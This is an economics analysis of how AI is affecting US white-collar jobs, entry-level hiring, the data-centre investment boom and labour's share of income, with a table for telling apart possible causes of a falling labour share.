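A shortfall in hiring should eventually show up in the number of white-collar jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work and training, compares white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 trend. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if the trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

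Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the shortfall of 1.5 million assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its pre-2019 rate. If annual growth would have been 0.3 percentage points lower after 2019 anyway, for instance because the population was ageing, the shortfall would be only about 800,000.

Office jobs began to decline in April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had reorganised any work around AI. Firms had hired heavily after the pandemic and interest rates had just risen steeply, and the report lists both as possible causes. AI better explains why office jobs have not come back than why they first declined.

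In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. That agrees with the payroll data, though advertisements are a rough guide to hiring, since a firm can hire several people through one notice or none at all.

### What the investment boom adds

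Companies' spending on AI data centres has reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and this raises output regardless of how productive AI is. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the economy would differ if that spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

That part amounts to 1.3 per cent of GDP, but GDP is only about 0.3 per cent higher as a result, mainly because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imported equipment, which does not count as American output. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also made households richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. These results come from one model, and they describe spending, not what the data centres will produce. Furman sees only faint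 signs so far that AI is raising productivity.

The AI investment boom is creating work for now, and a slump in AI shares could eliminate more jobs next year than automation does. The boom's longer-run effect on pay depends on whether it gives workers more capital to use. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the investment to average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than America's canals or railways took at their height. High profits paid for the first stage, as in Allen's account of Britain. This year, for the first time, the capital spending of the five largest builders is set to exceed their operating cash flow, so they are turning to borrowing and leases.

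Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Factory construction dropped by 22 per cent in a year, and office and warehouse construction by 13 per cent. Yango's model predicts this shift, and the Federal Reserve model has a similar effect through higher interest rates. But it is unclear how much AI has contributed, because remote work had already weakened demand for offices and a boom in subsidised factory building was ending.

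Data centres can also lower labour's share without anyone losing pay. Suppose the stock of AI chips is worth 3 per cent of annual output and has to earn a third of its value each year, mostly to replace chips that become obsolete. That adds 1 per cent to measured output, all of it capital income, and lowers labour's share from 53.0 to 52.5 per cent. The official share is calculated before depreciation, so it counts the money needed to replace chips as capital income. A share calculated after depreciation would fall much less.

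### Telling the causes apart

Labour's share can fall for several reasons that require different responses, so it is more useful when read together with profits and prices.

| Cause | Pay | Profits | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capital | Lags output in most jobs, then catches up as investment grows | High on new investment as well as old | Renting computing power stays expensive |
| Automation | Falls in exposed jobs compared with others | Rise at first in firms that automate | What those firms sell gets cheaper |
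| Power over customers | Buys less as prices rise | High, but firms invest little | Rise compared with costs |
| Weaker bargaining | Falls for the same job with the same technology | Rise by what workers lose | Change little |
| Expensive necessities | Keeps up at output prices but not at consumer prices | Change little | Food, housing and energy outrun other prices |
| High interest rates | Slows most in industries that depend on borrowing | Fall | Rise more slowly |

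Several of these could be at work in the United States at once. The evidence on young workers suggests automation in a few occupations. The large gap between pay and output per hour since 2022 is national, and no study of occupations exposed to AI comes close to explaining it. The investment boom rules out the simplest explanation based on power over customers, in which dominant firms keep their profits instead of investing them, but AI companies may be spending so much because they expect to have that power later.

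The price of work that AI takes over will be especially informative about who benefits. Suppose a firm sells a legal service for $100, of which $50 goes on staff and $50 on everything else, including a normal profit. AI then cuts the staff spending to $30 but adds $10 of computing. If rivals can do this too, the price falls to $90 and the saving goes to customers, including workers in other trades. If they can't, the price stays at $100 and only the owners gain. Staff pay drops from 50 per cent of the price to 33 in the first case and 30 in the second, so labour's share alone would hardly distinguish them.

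Experienced workers have so far kept their jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Firms that stop training juniors will have fewer experienced workers to choose from in ten years, which should push up those workers' pay. But if their employment also starts to fall while output in those occupations keeps growing, AI will have moved from the tasks firms give beginners to the tasks they give experienced workers.
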